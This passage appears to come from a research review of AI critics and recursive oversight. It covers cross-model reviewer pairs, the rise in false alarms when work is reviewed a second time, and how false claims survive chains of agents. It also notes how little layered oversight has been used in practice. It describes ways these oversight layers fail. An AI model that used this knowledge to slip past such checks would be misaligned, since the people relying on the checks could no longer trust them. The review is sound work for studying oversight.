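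Shared bias may not be the only reason self-checking helped so little. Qwen3 models already used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, which left less for a separate check to find. Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. All the verifiers judged answers rather than critiques, so the idea that meta-critics from another family would be better at catching false critiques is still an assumption.

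In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested pairs of reviewers on 30 Korean programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 errors, compared with 42.7% for two separate reviews by Claude. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored lower than Claude on its own, even though it was also a different model.

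A different model can also introduce new false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that some tool or feature did not exist. The count of 187 comes from a keyword search, and nobody checked it by hand.

The experiment covers 900 review sessions, but it needs independent replication. Song is the sole author and could not verify some of the records. One run of Claude's reviews was excluded because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. The remaining records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output. The scoring also counted real errors as false alarms if they had not been planted.

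### Reviewing the same work twice

Song's paper also cites a 62% rise in false alarms when a model reviews the same work again. The figure comes from *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), which used the same 30 documents. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each document, asked the author questions, received answers from a separate session and reviewed the document again. A fresh second reviewer saw only the document and did not know about the first review. The table shows averages per document.

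| Procedure | Planted errors found (of 5) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 30% |
| Second review after questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 20% |
| Fresh second review | 3.10 | 9.70 | 17% |

In these earlier results, repeated review raised recall from 53% to 61% with questions and answers, although the later paper says that it did not improve recall. Repeated review also added about nine false alarms for each newly found error. Precision also fell because Song counted repeated reports of the same error against it.

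Song suggests that reviewers invent problems in the second round because they have already found the easy errors. But the fresh reviewer added about 4.5 false alarms, fewer than the 5.2 in a single review, so combining two imperfect lists is enough to explain that increase in false alarms. Nobody removed the false reports from the first list before adding the second, so the study shows what happens when reviews accumulate, not when a meta-critic filters them.

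Song also noticed in a pilot test that second reviewers began to criticize the author's answers instead of the document. In one case, three of four new findings were about the answers. An instruction to focus on the document reduced false alarms only slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5 per document. Critics higher in a stack, which read several layers of commentary, might likewise criticize the commentary instead of the original work.

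### Long chains on open-ended work

No published experiment appears to have run a long chain of critics on open-ended work, such as a research report, and followed individual false claims from layer to layer. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) comes closest, but its agents wrote and summarized instead of criticizing. Each agent received only the text from the one before it. In one example, the first agent gave a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. Without a check, 60.7% of false claims survived to the end, and a check on the final text lowered that only to 58.4%. Earlier agents had rewritten the text and lost the information needed to verify the original claims.

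Critics might avoid this if every layer could read the original work and all the earlier critiques, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. But people at the top of a real stack would often have to rely on a much shorter account, because recursive oversight is meant to save them from reading everything. Tests on short exam questions can't show how much that matters. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends checking AI research with something less likely to share the agents' errors, such as an executable test or a new measurement, though some claims in a report can't be checked this way.

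To follow false claims through a stack of critics, researchers would have to judge each statement in a critique separately. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) developed an early method for this, which splits critiques into small units of information. Researchers could then record which false claims each critic removes, passes on or adds, and which true ones it loses. They would need to include both sound and flawed work, because if all the work were sound, a critic that deletes every complaint would look perfect.

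There is little evidence from real use so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using such oversight protocols in production. DeepSeek did use a meta-verifier in training, but only as a single layer above its proof verifier.

There has been little testing of even one layer of human review above an AI critic on open-ended work. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) had four people rate a conference submission on the basis of the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't show whether the critique helped people judge the submission more consistently or drew their attention to the same points and away from others.
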